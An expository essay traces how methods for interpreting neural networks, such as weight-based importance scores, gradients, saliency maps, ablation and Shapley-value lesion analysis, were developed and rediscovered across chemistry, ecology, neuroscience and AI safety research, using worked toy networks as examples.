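# Methods for interpreting neural networks that arose in physics, chemistry and neuroscience

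## What it means to interpret a network, and who has tried

An artificial neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through many small sums. Its makers show it examples, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers inside it until its outputs are close to right, so nobody specifies how the finished network works. Interpreting a network means finding out from its internal parts how it produces its behaviour.

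Neuroscientists had long faced the problem of interpreting networks in brains when chemists and ecologists met it in the 1990s, in artificial networks of a few dozen units. Physicists took it up hoping to extract laws of nature from trained models. AI safety researchers, who try to keep advanced AI systems from doing harm, began working on it around 2020 and now study language models with billions of adjustable numbers. Several times, these groups have developed much the same method years apart and under different names, and the later group has not always known what the earlier one had learned about when the method fails.

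### A network small enough to work by hand

Smits, Melssen and colleagues (1994), in *Using artificial neural networks for solving chemical problems*, explained the standard design to analytical chemists. The units are arranged in an input layer, which holds the measurements, one or more hidden layers, and an output layer, which gives the answer. Each hidden unit multiplies every input by a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another, then adds up the results and its own constant, the bias. It passes the total *s* through an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which gives a value between 0 and 1. That value is the unit's activation for that input. The activations of a whole layer form a vector, an ordered list of numbers that can also be pictured as a point in space.

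An invented network predicts how well an alga grows based on two nutrients in the water, each absent (0) or present (1). It has two hidden units, A and B. Both give each nutrient a weight of 6, but A has a bias of −3 and B a bias of −9. The network's output is A minus B. If the water holds only nutrient 1, A's total is 6 − 3 = 3, which the sigmoid curve turns into 0.95. B's total is 6 − 9 = −3, which becomes 0.05. The predicted growth, calculated from the unrounded values, is 0.91.

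| Nutrient 1 | Nutrient 2 | Unit A | Unit B | Predicted growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.91 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Either nutrient alone feeds the alga, but the two together poison it. In a real network, training would set the weights. They start at random. Training compares each output with the correct one, and a rule called backpropagation works backwards from the error and adjusts every weight slightly. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with each input.

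Knowing all eight numbers in the network (four weights into the hidden layer, two out of it and two biases) doesn't make it easy to tell whether nutrient 1 helps the alga. Both of the nutrient's weights are +6, yet adding it raises the prediction by 0.86 in clean water and lowers it by 0.86 in water that already contains nutrient 2. Multiplying the weights along each route from nutrient 1 to the output and adding the products gives 6 × 1 + 6 × (−1) = 0, from which a reader might mistakenly conclude that the nutrient does nothing.

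Other sets of eight numbers would give the same predictions. Suppose we reverse the sign of every weight and bias at unit A, so that its activation becomes 1 − A, then subtract that activation from the output instead of adding it, and add a constant 1. Every prediction stays the same, but under the new weights the nutrients switch the unit off. Statisticians call an explanation identifiable when the available data determine it uniquely, so the weights are not identifiable from the predictions. Chemists recognized this problem early. Smits and colleagues warned that a network's solution depends on its random starting weights, whereas linear discriminant analysis, an older way of drawing a line between two classes, gives a single best answer when its assumptions hold. They also pointed out that a network that passes its data through a narrow linear layer finds the same reduced description as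 principal component analysis, the usual statistical method for reducing many variables to a few, except for a rotation. The layer can then be interpreted as a whole, but not unit by unit.

One can still understand the alga network by working out all four cases. A network with a hundred on-off inputs would have about 10^30 cases.

### Terms for taking a network apart

Researchers who cannot list every case can observe the network as it runs or intervene in it. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, use this distinction to sort the whole range of current methods. The alga network is big enough to show how the main ones work.

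Ablation is the simplest kind of interference. The researcher removes or silences a part and looks at what changes, as with a lesion in a brain. Holding unit B at zero barely changes three of the four predictions, but it raises the prediction for water with both nutrients from 0.05 to 1.00. B acts as a veto in that case, and a researcher who ablated B without testing that case would miss it.

An attribution is a score for how much an input, or an internal part of the network, contributed to an output. For water containing only nutrient 1, one reasonable score is the drop in predicted growth when the nutrient is removed, which is 0.86. Another common score is the gradient, the slope of the output as the input changes very slightly. Here the gradient is exactly zero because the prediction is at a peak, where a trace more or less of the nutrient makes almost no difference. Both scores are correct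 and people call both "importance", but the first measures the effect of removing the nutrient and the second measures the effect of changing its amount slightly.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read some property from a network's activations. Neuroscientists do the same with brain recordings and call the classifier a decoder. A probe on the hidden layer could easily tell clean water from water with both nutrients, since A is 0.05 in one case and 1.00 in the other, but the network's output is 0.05 in both. A probe's success therefore shows that the information is present without showing that the network uses it. No probe could tell which nutrient is present when only one is, because the two cases produce identical activations. A cruder method, which needs no training, subtracts the average activation vector without the property from the average with it. For "both nutrients present",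 this difference of means is 0.35 along A and 0.92 along B, so it points mostly along the veto unit.

Unit B is also an example of a feature, meaning a unit or direction in a network's activations that people take to stand for one property of the input. In larger networks, single units seldom correspond to one property. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes units that respond to unrelated things, such as pictures of cats and pictures of cars. One explanation it reviews is superposition. A layer of *n* units has only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions at *nearly* right angles grows exponentially with *n*, so a network can store far more features than it has units, though the features then interfere with one another somewhat. Tools such as the sparse autoencoder are meant to separate these features. A sparse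 autoencoder is a second, small network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned set. The directions it finds may not be the network's own, so the question of identifiability arises here too.

### The people who needed answers

Specialists in chemometrics, the branch of chemistry that uses statistical methods to extract information from measurements, took up neural networks around 1990. Smits and colleagues had used them to recognise chemical groups in infrared spectra and to sort algae by the light they scatter and emit. Their networks were tiny, and the tutorial gives 200 inputs and twenty hidden units as an example of a network that might be too large. Ecologists fitted similar networks to habitat measurements. Both groups were used to regression, which gives each variable a coefficient with a size and a sign, and they wanted the same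 from a network. Even a network that predicted well was of limited use for deciding what to measure next if they couldn't tell which variables mattered.

Artificial neural networks began as models of nerve cells. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts defined simple logical units in an attempt to understand the nervous system. Neuroscientists have long recorded from neurons, studied the effects of lesions and, more recently, mapped connectomes (all the neurons of a nervous system and the synapses that join them). They also train artificial networks on the tasks that animals perform and study the result as a model of the brain. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) point out in *Mechanistic?* that researchers can intervene in an artificial network with a rigour that is impossible in the human brain. Neuroscientists who study only brains see a fraction of the activity and can seldom repeat an experiment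 exactly, so they have had much practice in considering what partial evidence can support.

Physicists mostly wanted to recover the law a network had learned as an equation, or at least to find out whether some unit tracked a quantity such as energy. If a network accurately predicts the swing of a pendulum, for example, its weights contain something equivalent to a law of motion. The correct law for a pendulum is already in textbooks, so physicists could check their interpretation against it, while ecologists usually had no known answer to check against. Bereska and Gavves list physics, neuroscience and systems biology among the fields that present-day interpretability draws on, but they cite no work from any of them in that sentence.

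Chris Olah, an AI safety researcher, coined "mechanistic interpretability", now the usual name for this work. The term entered public use with a series of online articles that researchers at OpenAI began in March 2020. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Olah wanted to distinguish the work from saliency maps, the dominant method at the time, which highlight the pixels that mattered to an image classifier. An early definition compared the task to reverse engineering a compiled program into readable source code. Many of the people who joined the AI safety researchers came from outside machine learning, drawn by the argument that advanced models could threaten human survival and that understanding them would reduce the danger. Until the middle of 2023 the community published mainly on blogs and forums, and some members opposed formal publication because they feared it would speed up the development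 of dangerous capabilities. The community turned to language models in 2021, and researchers in language processing, who had been studying the insides of such models for years, soon accused it of reinventing their tools.

### Why the same method turns up twice

Such repetition is common in science. The sociologist Robert Merton gave the standard account in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), where he used the word "multiples" for similar discoveries by scientists working independently, whether at the same time or years apart. Once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people are working on a problem, more than one of them will probably solve it. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had listed some 150 cases by 1922. Merton noticed that the idea of multiples was itself a multiple, since observers from Macaulay to Einstein had repeatedly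 remarked on them without developing the idea much further. Backpropagation is another example. According to Smits and colleagues, three groups developed it almost simultaneously.

Publication does not prevent rediscovery. Merton described rediscovery as sending a signal again after the first one was lost in the noise of a very large information system. Sometimes a discovery is hardly communicated at all. Many of Henry Cavendish's findings remained unknown after his death, and other people made them again. *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts this example from Merton's 1961 paper, in which he even proposed that every discovery is in principle a multiple, so that the ones made only once need explaining.

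In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) searched more than 40 million journal articles for papers that had independently displaced the same older reference, meaning that later authors cited them instead of it. They found that breakthroughs tend to come as multiples, as Merton held, but that some have far more co-discoverers than his statistical model allows. The method counts two papers as equivalent if they play the same part in the citation record, which does not establish that they contain the same idea.

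### Telling borrowing from coincidence

Two similar methods may be related in different ways. One is borrowing with credit, where the later authors learned of the earlier method, used it and cited it. A citation is good but imperfect evidence of borrowing, because authors sometimes add one at a reviewer's request after working out the method independently. A citation can also credit the wrong source. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a network into another to see what changes. A popular 2022 guide by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda credited it to a paper from that year, but Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its first use on neural networks to two papers from 2020.

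Other signs of borrowing without credit include a shared supervisor, a shared mistake, the same odd notation, or the same arbitrary choice, which two people would be unlikely to make independently. Such borrowing need not be dishonest, because some ideas become so familiar that people stop citing anyone for them. Sociologists of science call this obliteration by incorporation.

Independent invention means devising a method without knowing of an earlier equivalent. Dates and reference lists can make it likely, and the authors' own statements can make it more likely, especially when they come with an embarrassed correction. Such statements still deserve some caution, since Merton's rule of thumb was that when a biographer calls a scientist indifferent to priority, a dispute over priority probably appears a few pages later.

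Two methods may also merely resemble each other, sharing a name or general form but computing different things. Writing both as formulas and running them on the same network can reveal the difference. On the alga network, removing nutrient 1 gives an importance of 0.86 and the gradient gives zero, so inventing one of these scores did not amount to inventing the other. The historians Bowler and Morus (2020) raise the same doubt about the conservation of energy, a well-known case of multiple discovery. Its discoverers described their findings in different ways, and the word "energy" came into use for the conserved quantity only rather late. Later readers, who already knew what to look for, may have made the findings seem more alike than they were.

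A missing citation is weak evidence that an author did not know a method. MacRoberts and MacRoberts (2010), in *Problems of citation analysis*, compared the content of biogeography articles with their reference lists and found that most of the influences on an article went uncited. Some types of source were regularly credited, while others that were used just as heavily were regularly left out. Other fields may do better or worse than biogeography. Citation counts also miss much of the work in mechanistic interpretability because, as Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found when they tried to survey the field, it appears on blogs and forums that research databases do not list. A missing citation is stronger evidence when something else supports it, for example when a paper presents a problem as new although earlier work had already solved it.

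Showing that the repetition did harm requires still more evidence. Suppose chemists had published a correction to an importance score, and a later team, unaware of it, ranked the parts of a language model with the uncorrected version. Someone would have to redo the ranking with the correction and see whether the order changed. If it didn't, the only loss was the time spent inventing the score twice. Merton would not have considered even that time wasted, because a discovery is more likely to be noticed when several people make it.

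## Ranking a network's inputs by importance in chemistry and ecology

In a 2004 paper, ecologists showed that the formula most in their field used to rank a network's inputs by importance was the worst of those they tested. Scientists in other fields have kept using it.

The inputs were usually measurements. In *Neural Networks Tutorial*, a guide for analytical chemists, the typical network takes in how much light a sample absorbs at different wavelengths and outputs the concentration of one substance. A chemist who knows which wavelengths most affect the network's output can check whether the substance absorbs light at those wavelengths.

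### Adding up the weights

In 1991 G. D. Garson published a formula in the magazine *AI Expert* that ranks inputs from the weights alone. Kingston, Maier and Lambert, in *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks for Hydrological Prediction*, go through it step by step. Multiply the two weights on each route from an input through a hidden unit to the output, and drop any minus sign. Then divide each input's product by the total for all inputs at that hidden unit, which gives the input's share of the unit. An input's importance is the sum of its shares over all hidden units, rescaled so that the importances of all inputs add up to 100%. If *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight from input *i* to hidden unit *j*, and *v*ⱼ the weight from that unit to the output, the importance of input *i* is proportional to

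Σⱼ ( |*w*ᵢⱼ*v*ⱼ| / Σₖ |*w*ₖⱼ*v*ⱼ| )

The output weight *v*ⱼ is in both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so it cancels. A hidden unit that hardly affects the output therefore counts as much as one that dominates it. *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization* includes the simplified formula, which has no output weights. Other scientists use a different formula under the same name. *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment* calculates the shares from the input weights alone and multiplies each share by |*v*ⱼ|, so hidden units with stronger output weights count for more. *Modeling the relationship between residents' happiness and human settlement quality* has a third formula, with squared weights.

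The choice of version can change the ranking. Suppose input A has weights of 3 and 1 to two hidden units, input B has weights of 1 and 3, and the output weights are 10 and 1. In a version where the output weights cancel, A and B get 50% each. In one where they don't, A gets 70% and B 30%. The second result looks more sensible because A feeds mainly into the unit with the larger output weight, but it depends on how the weights are scaled. If the hidden units are linear, meaning that they pass on their totals unchanged, multiplying the weights into that unit by 10 and dividing its output weight by 10 doesn't change any prediction, but it lowers A's importance to 50%.

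All the versions drop the signs, and Kingston and colleagues explain why this is a mistake. An input may raise the output through one hidden unit and lower it through another. The two effects should offset each other, but without their signs they add up. Julian Olden and Donald Jackson had used a simple alternative in 2002, the connection-weight sum, which keeps the signs:

*C*ᵢ = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ*v*ⱼ

It is the same sum that came to zero for nutrient 1 in the alga network.

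Each formula goes wrong in a small network where A has weights of +2 and −2 to the two hidden units, B has +1 and +1, and both output weights are 1. Garson's formula assigns A two thirds of each hidden unit, so its importance is 67%. If the units are linear, however, the output is (2A + B) + (−2A + B) = 2B, and A has no effect. The connection-weight sum correctly gives A a score of 2 − 2 = 0 in this case.

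If the hidden units are rectified, as they are in many modern networks, each one passes on its total when that is positive and gives 0 otherwise. When B is 0, one unit responds to positive values of A and the other to negative values, and the output is 2|A|. The output then depends only on A, but A's connection-weight sum is still zero.

| Score for input A, measured at A = 1 and B = 0 | Linear units | Rectified units |
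|---|---|---|
| Garson's formula | 67% | 67% |
| Connection-weight sum | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient | 0 | 2 |
| Drop in output when A is set to 0 | 0 | 2 |

The two weight formulas give the same results for these networks because neither accounts for the function each hidden unit applies to its total input. No other single number could describe A's importance either, because A's effect depends on B. If B is 1 instead of 0, moving A anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5 leaves the output at 2, and only larger values of A change it.

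*Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* (Mendez, Broadhurst and Reinke, 2020) shows, by multiplying out the weights, that in a fully linear network an input's connection-weight sum is exactly its coefficient in a regression equation. But *Neural Networks Tutorial* advises chemists to build a network only if they know or suspect that their data are non-linear, so the formula is guaranteed to work only when there is little reason to use a network.

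### Trying the formulas on simulated data

Ecologists compared several importance scores on field data in 2003, but nobody knew the true ranking of the inputs, so the comparison couldn't show which score was right. Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, generated data from numerical relationships they had set themselves and compared each method's ranking with the true one. The average similarity was 0.92 for connection weights and between 0.28 and 0.74 for the other methods. Only connection weights consistently ranked all the inputs correctly, while the other methods identified the first few at best. Garson's formula, the method ecologists used most, did worst.

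Operations researchers had run a similar test seven years earlier. *Determining the saliency of input variables in neural network classifiers* (1997) found that a measure based on connection weights did well at picking out the significant inputs in simulated data.

A score that matches regression coefficients should do well on data that suits regression, so non-linear data is a harder test. *An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance*, published in 2007, tests a method on simulated data with linear relationships, non-linear relationships and inputs that vary together. The method replaces each input in turn with random values to find out how much the network's predictions depend on it. It ranked the inputs correctly on every data set and did as well as connection weights or better.

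Kingston and colleagues may have encountered the same weakness without recognising it. They made an artificial time series in which each value depended on the values 1, 4 and 9 steps earlier, with coefficients of 0.3, −0.6 and −0.5, plus noise. They trained a network on the previous fifteen values and used a test adapted from Olden and Jackson to choose which inputs to keep. The test shuffles the target values, retrains the network many times, and keeps an input only if its connection weight from the real data exceeds 95% of those from the shuffled data. AI researchers later applied a related idea to saliency maps by randomising a network's weights. In Kingston and colleagues' experiment, the test kept only the three correct inputs and removed the hidden layer. The remaining network's connection weights were close to the true coefficients.

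An earlier version of the network had all fifteen inputs and two hidden units. Its largest connection weights, about 3.5 each, belonged to the values 12 and 13 steps back, which play no part in generating the series. Kingston and colleagues concluded that this network had learned the wrong relationship. Yet its prediction error was almost the same as the correct network's (0.542 against 0.544), and their predictions nearly coincided on a graph. If two irrelevant inputs had several times the influence of the true causes, the predictions should have looked very different. It seems at least as likely that the connection weights were a poor measure of the inputs' influence in a network with non-linear hidden units.

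Even people who read the ecologists' papers could miss the correction. In R-bloggers' *Variable importance in neural networks* (2013), a blogger called Marcus modified Garson's formula to keep the signs of the weights and wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had done so before. The post's short reference list includes Olden and Jackson's 2002 article, which had already used a score that keeps the signs. NeuralNetTools, a package for the statistical language R, now offers both methods, and its documentation on CRAN, the archive of R packages, warns that Garson's can mislead when weights of opposite sign cancel. Chemists still use Garson's method. *A novel MOF-based electrochemical sensor for simultaneous quantification of nitrophenols*, for example, uses it to rank the two electric currents from which a network calculates the concentrations of two pollutants.

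### Changing the inputs instead

One can also measure an input's importance without examining the weights, by changing the input and observing the output. Klimasauskas explained this method to programmers in *Neural Nets Tell Why* in 1991, the same year as Garson's article. The programmer adds a small amount to one input and runs the network, then subtracts the same amount from the original value and runs it again. Dividing the difference between the two outputs by the difference between the two input values estimates the gradient for that one case.

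Klimasauskas imagines a network that scores loan applications and rejects any below 0.5. One applicant scores 0.30. Raising their income by 10% would lift the score to 0.60, while owning a home instead of renting would lift it only to 0.31, so low income is the main reason for the rejection. For another applicant, home ownership might matter most.

The article also warns that an input can matter even if a small change in it has no effect, a problem later researchers would meet again. Outputs tend to change near the border between two decisions and stay flat elsewhere, so Klimasauskas suggested increasing the change until the output responded. This works on the alga network, where the gradient missed the effect of removing a lone nutrient.

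In chemistry, Nord and Jacobsson (1998), in *A novel method for examination of the variable contribution*, made a large change to each input in turn by setting it to zero. They also calculated a linear regression coefficient for each input to get the direction of its effect. They compared the results with partial least squares, the standard method in chemometrics, which condenses many correlated measurements into a few combinations and fits a linear regression to those. Their three data sets covered the separation of mirror-image molecules, the effect of molecular structure on how long a compound takes to pass through a separating column, and secondary ion mass spectrometry, which identifies the ions knocked off a surface.

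The networks and partial least squares agreed closely on the column data and the mass spectra but disagreed on the mirror-image molecules, where the relationship was non-linear. The agreement is reassuring, but only for cases in which the chemists could have managed without a network. A linear method can't be used to check the network's ranking in the non-linear case, so the network may have captured a real effect there, or the importance score may have been wrong. Mendez and colleagues made a similar comparison 22 years later, using measurements of small molecules in living organisms, and also found that the network's connection weights and partial least squares picked out similar molecules.

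Real data came with no known correct answer to check against, so Andersson, Åberg and Jacobsson used synthetic data in 2000, four years before Olden and colleagues did so in ecology. One of their methods set the weights leading out of each input to zero. This has the same effect on the output as setting the input to zero, because the product of input and weight is zero either way. Their other method varied the inputs systematically, either one at a time with the rest held constant or several together. Varying inputs together matters for a network like the alga one, where the two nutrients interact. The results matched the functions used to generate the data.

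### Slopes for molecules

Drug designers had a particular reason to want explanations, since a chemist who knows which part of a molecule makes it toxic can try replacing that part. By 2003 there was already a large literature on networks that predict the properties of molecules. *Neural networks as a method for elucidating structure–property relationships for organic compounds* (Halberstam, Baskin and colleagues, 2003) lists 159 references. Some researchers looked inside the networks. *Analysis of the Internal Representations Developed by Neural Networks for Structures* (Micheli, Sperduti and colleagues) examines the hidden layers of a network that predicted the activity of benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives.

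In 2002 Igor Baskin and colleagues proposed interpreting such networks by their derivatives. For each input, they calculated the slope of the output with respect to that input at every compound in the data, and took the mean and variance of those slopes. The mean corresponds to a regression coefficient. A large variance means that the input's effect depends on the compound, so it can't be described by a single coefficient. They also calculated second derivatives, which measure how a slope changes. In the rectified network above, with B at zero, the slope for A is +2 when A is positive and −2 when it is negative. If both are equally common, the mean is 0, like the connection-weight sum, but the variance is 4, which shows that A affects the output.

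Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, also used slopes, but to explain one prediction at a time. If a model gives each case *x* a probability *p*(*x*) of belonging to a class, the explanation for a case *x*₀ is the gradient ∇*p*(*x*₀), a list with one slope per input. The sign of each slope shows whether a small increase in that input would raise or lower the probability, and the size shows by how much. The method works for any model with a smooth output. For models that output only a label, the team fitted a smooth approximation to the model's predictions and took its gradient.

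Baehrens and colleagues mainly tested their method on mutagenicity, a compound's tendency to damage DNA. They had laboratory results for 6,512 compounds and described each by how often each of 142 substructures appeared in it. They trained a Gaussian process classifier, a statistical model that isn't a neural network, on 2,000 compounds and calculated gradients for the other 4,512. Chemists already knew ten of the substructures as toxicophores, which tend to make a molecule mutagenic, and five as detoxicophores, which counteract them. When they ranked all 142 substructures by average gradient, nine of the toxicophores came near the top, with a mean rank of 19, while the detoxicophores had a mean rank of 138.

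The remaining toxicophore, aromatic nitrosamine, came 81st. Few compounds in the data contained it, so the model had probably never learned that it was harmful. If so, the gradient correctly described a wrong model, a distinction that Baehrens and colleagues draw themselves. A match with textbook chemistry requires both a good model and a good explanation, so when there is a mismatch, their test can't show which of them failed.

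Explaining each prediction separately can reveal exceptions that a single ranking for all compounds would hide. An epoxide, a small ring containing an oxygen atom, usually makes a molecule more mutagenic, and the slopes for most compounds that contained one were positive. For steroids with an epoxide, however, nearly all the slopes were just below zero. Toxicologists had reported in 1983 that epoxides do not make steroids more mutagenic, but the model had not been given this information.

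Baehrens and colleagues also discussed how the method fails. The probability can peak at the centre of a cluster of similar cases, where every slope is then zero. They recommended looking at the second derivatives there, which can show that an input matters but not in which direction. Second derivatives don't help if the probability is completely flat around a case. They also noticed that a single odd data point can distort the slopes near it, and proposed averaging the slopes over a small region.

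Their reference list includes many papers on drug discovery but none of the work by Garson, Olden, Nord and Jacobsson, Andersson or Baskin. They knew that their method resembled sensitivity analysis, and they cited other attempts to explain individual predictions. Even so, they wrote in their abstract that decision trees were the only existing method that could do this, 18 years after Klimasauskas had published a program that explained a neural network's individual predictions. The gap in their reading doesn't seem to have hurt their work much. They rediscovered the problem of the flat gradient, and their graphs of the slopes' distribution contain much the same information as Baskin's variances.

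### From molecules to pixels

Computer vision researchers turned to gradients in 2013, when Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman published *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. Like the chemists, they started from a linear model, in which the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. A deep network isn't linear, but near any given image it is approximately so, and the weights of that linear approximation are the gradient. Backpropagation can calculate the gradient for all the pixels in a single pass. For a colour image, they took the largest absolute gradient value among each pixel's colour channels and displayed the results as a saliency map.

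Saliency maps drop the signs, as Garson's method does, but at a less harmful point. Backpropagation adds up the effects along all routes from a pixel to the output with their signs intact, so opposing effects cancel before the sign is dropped. In the linear example above, a saliency map would correctly give A a score of zero. But it can't show whether brightening a pixel would make the network more or less confident. *Interpretability of SAR/QSAR Models of any Complexity by Atomic Contributions* uses a similar kind of picture that keeps this information, with colours on a drawing of the molecule showing which parts raise the predicted property and which lower it.

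Simonyan and colleagues tested their maps by using them to locate objects in photographs. The network had been trained only on what each photograph showed, not where the object was. In an international competition that allowed five guesses per image, their method failed on 46.4% of the images, while the winner, which had been trained on the objects' locations, failed on 29.9%. This is impressive for a by-product of classification, but it doesn't test whether the maps explain how the network classifies images, because a map can outline a dog perfectly even if the network recognised the dog by the grass around it.

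In the same year, Zeiler and Fergus covered parts of an image and watched how the classifier's output changed. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), they called this a sensitivity analysis, the term Klimasauskas had used. It is the image counterpart of Nord and Jacobsson's method of setting inputs to zero.

The citations show one clear link between chemistry and image recognition. Simonyan and colleagues' paper has thirteen references, including one to Baehrens and colleagues, whom they credit with a similar technique "in the context of Bayesian classification". They don't mention mutagenicity, and none of the other references is to work in chemistry or ecology. They also don't discuss the flat gradient, although Baehrens and colleagues had devoted part of their paper to it. But they avoided one cause of it by taking the slope of the network's raw score for a class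 instead of the probability, which levels off near 1 when the network is confident.

Klaus-Robert Müller also connected chemistry to image recognition, as a co-author of both the mutagenicity paper and *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015), which compares ways of producing such maps for images. Its references include the mutagenicity paper, an article on interpreting models in *Molecular Informatics* and one on sensitivity maps for brain imaging. The gradient method thus passed from chemistry to image recognition with credit, but the older research on weight formulas and on setting inputs to zero did not.

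Researchers later found new ways to address these problems. In 2017 Smilkov and colleagues introduced SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many slightly altered copies of an image, much as Baehrens and colleagues had proposed averaging gradients over a small region. The same year, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced integrated gradients, which deals with flat spots by adding up the slopes along a path from a neutral starting point, such as a black image, to the actual input. On the alga network, a path from clean water to water with nutrient 1 gives that nutrient a score of 0.86, the same score as removing it. Integrated gradients achieves what Klimasauskas wanted from a larger change, and it also divides the total effect among the inputs when several change at once. Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for sharing credit, divide the total differently.

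Gradients remain popular with researchers who study language models because one backward pass scores every internal part, whereas removing parts one at a time requires a separate run for each. The gradient gives a quick estimate of the effect of changing a part's activation. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that this estimate can miss important parts for two reasons. Effects along different routes through the model can nearly cancel in the estimate when they don't in reality. Attention weights, which set how much the model draws on each earlier word, can also reach a level where a small change has little effect but a large one has a great effect. To address the second problem, they recalculated the attention weights for the full change instead of relying on the slope, a remedy close to the one Klimasauskas had suggested in 1991.

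## Removing parts of a network and sharing out the credit

Removing a part of a network directly measures the effect of its removal, which a gradient only estimates, but this method can mislead researchers too. If two parts can each do the same job, removing either one alone changes nothing, so someone who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters.

In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) explain that neuroscientists usually infer that a brain region contributes to a behaviour if damaging the region impairs that behaviour. Double dissociation is a more careful version that uses two lesions. If one lesion impairs behaviour X but not Y, and the other impairs Y but not X, researchers conclude that the two regions work independently. Both methods damage one region at a time, and both can fail because a lesion may disturb distant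 regions, even ones with no direct connection to the damaged site.

Shutting down part of the parietal cortex on one side of a cat's brain makes the cat ignore everything in the opposite half of its visual field, but shutting down certain structures on the other side as well reverses the deficit. Neuroscientists call this the Sprague effect. Lesioning one structure at a time would make that part of the cortex seem necessary for attention and would not reveal the effect.

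### Two units, either of which is enough

Suppose a network has two units and scores 1 if it answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Either unit alone is enough for a correct answer. Removing just one unit leaves the score at 1, so each gets an importance of 0, but removing both lowers the score to 0.

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its players, which also works for units in a network. The rule adds players one at a time, credits each with the resulting increase in winnings, and averages each player's credit over every possible order of joining. If unit 1 joins first, it gets 1 and unit 2 gets 0. If unit 2 joins first, the credits are reversed, so each unit gets one half on average.

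For a set *N* of *n* parts, the Shapley value of part *i* is

φᵢ = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here *S* is any group of parts that doesn't include *i*, |*S*| is its size, and v(*S*) is the score when only the parts in *S* are working. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*, and the second is what *i* adds to *S*. With two units, both fractions are ½, so φ₁ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = ½.

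*An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) lists four conditions that only this formula satisfies. The shares add up to the total. Interchangeable players get equal shares, and a player who never makes a difference gets nothing. If two games are added together, each player's share in the combined game is the sum of that player's shares in the two games.

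The Shapley value, however, can be the same for two units that back each other up and two that are useless apart. If the network is changed so that a correct answer needs both units, each contributes nothing by joining first and 1 by joining second, so each again gets one half. To distinguish the two cases, one can take the pair's joint contribution and subtract what each unit contributes when the other is missing.

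| Score | Either unit is enough | Both units are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from removing one unit from the intact network | 0 | 1 |
| Gain from restoring one unit when both are missing | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each unit | ½ | ½ |
| Interaction of the pair | −1 | +1 |

With only two units, the Shapley value is simply the average of the first two rows.

### Lesions in combination

Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004), in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, turned Shapley's rule into a method for analysing lesions, called multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005) explain the procedure in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*. The researcher chooses the parts to study and a measure of performance, then disables a set of those parts at once and measures the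 system's performance. Repeating this with other sets gives v(*S*) for many groups of intact parts, and the Shapley formula converts these measurements into one contribution per part. A negative contribution means that, on average, the system performs better without the part.

A full analysis needs a measurement for every possible set of parts, and *n* parts have 2ⁿ sets. Kaufman and colleagues dealt with missing experiments by training a statistical model on the sets that biologists had tested and using it to predict the rest. Researchers can instead sample random orders, adding the parts to an empty network in each order and recording how much performance changes at each step. A part's score is the average change it produces over many orders. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2006), in *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value*, introduced versions of the method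 for larger systems and tested them on networks of up to 100 elements that controlled simulated foraging animals. A thousand orders can be enough, since *A general framework for characterizing optimal communication in brain networks* reports an almost perfect correlation between results from 1,000 and 10,000 orders.

The 2004 paper applied the method to a model of the neurons that control swimming in the lamprey, an eel-like fish, and to experiments in which researchers temporarily shut down parts of cats' brains by cooling them. Kaufman and colleagues then reanalysed an older experiment on the nematode worm *C. elegans*, in which Cornelia Bargmann and Robert Horvitz had killed chemical-sensing neurons with a laser and counted how often the worms reached an attractant. The reanalysis found that one pair of neurons, ASE, was the most important for every attractant, as Bargmann and Horvitz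 had concluded. It also found something new, that another pair, ASH, contributed negatively. This fits later experiments in which ASH helped worms avoid toxic chemicals.

These numbers depend heavily on the statistical model. Eight pairs of neurons give 256 possible sets, of which the biologists had tested 31. In cross-validation, the model explained between 65% and 80% of the variation in performance, depending on the attractant. Kaufman and colleagues argue that errors in the individual predictions mostly cancel when averaged, which is true if the model has no systematic bias. But if the model had missed an interaction that appears only in untested sets, averaging wouldn't correct the error.

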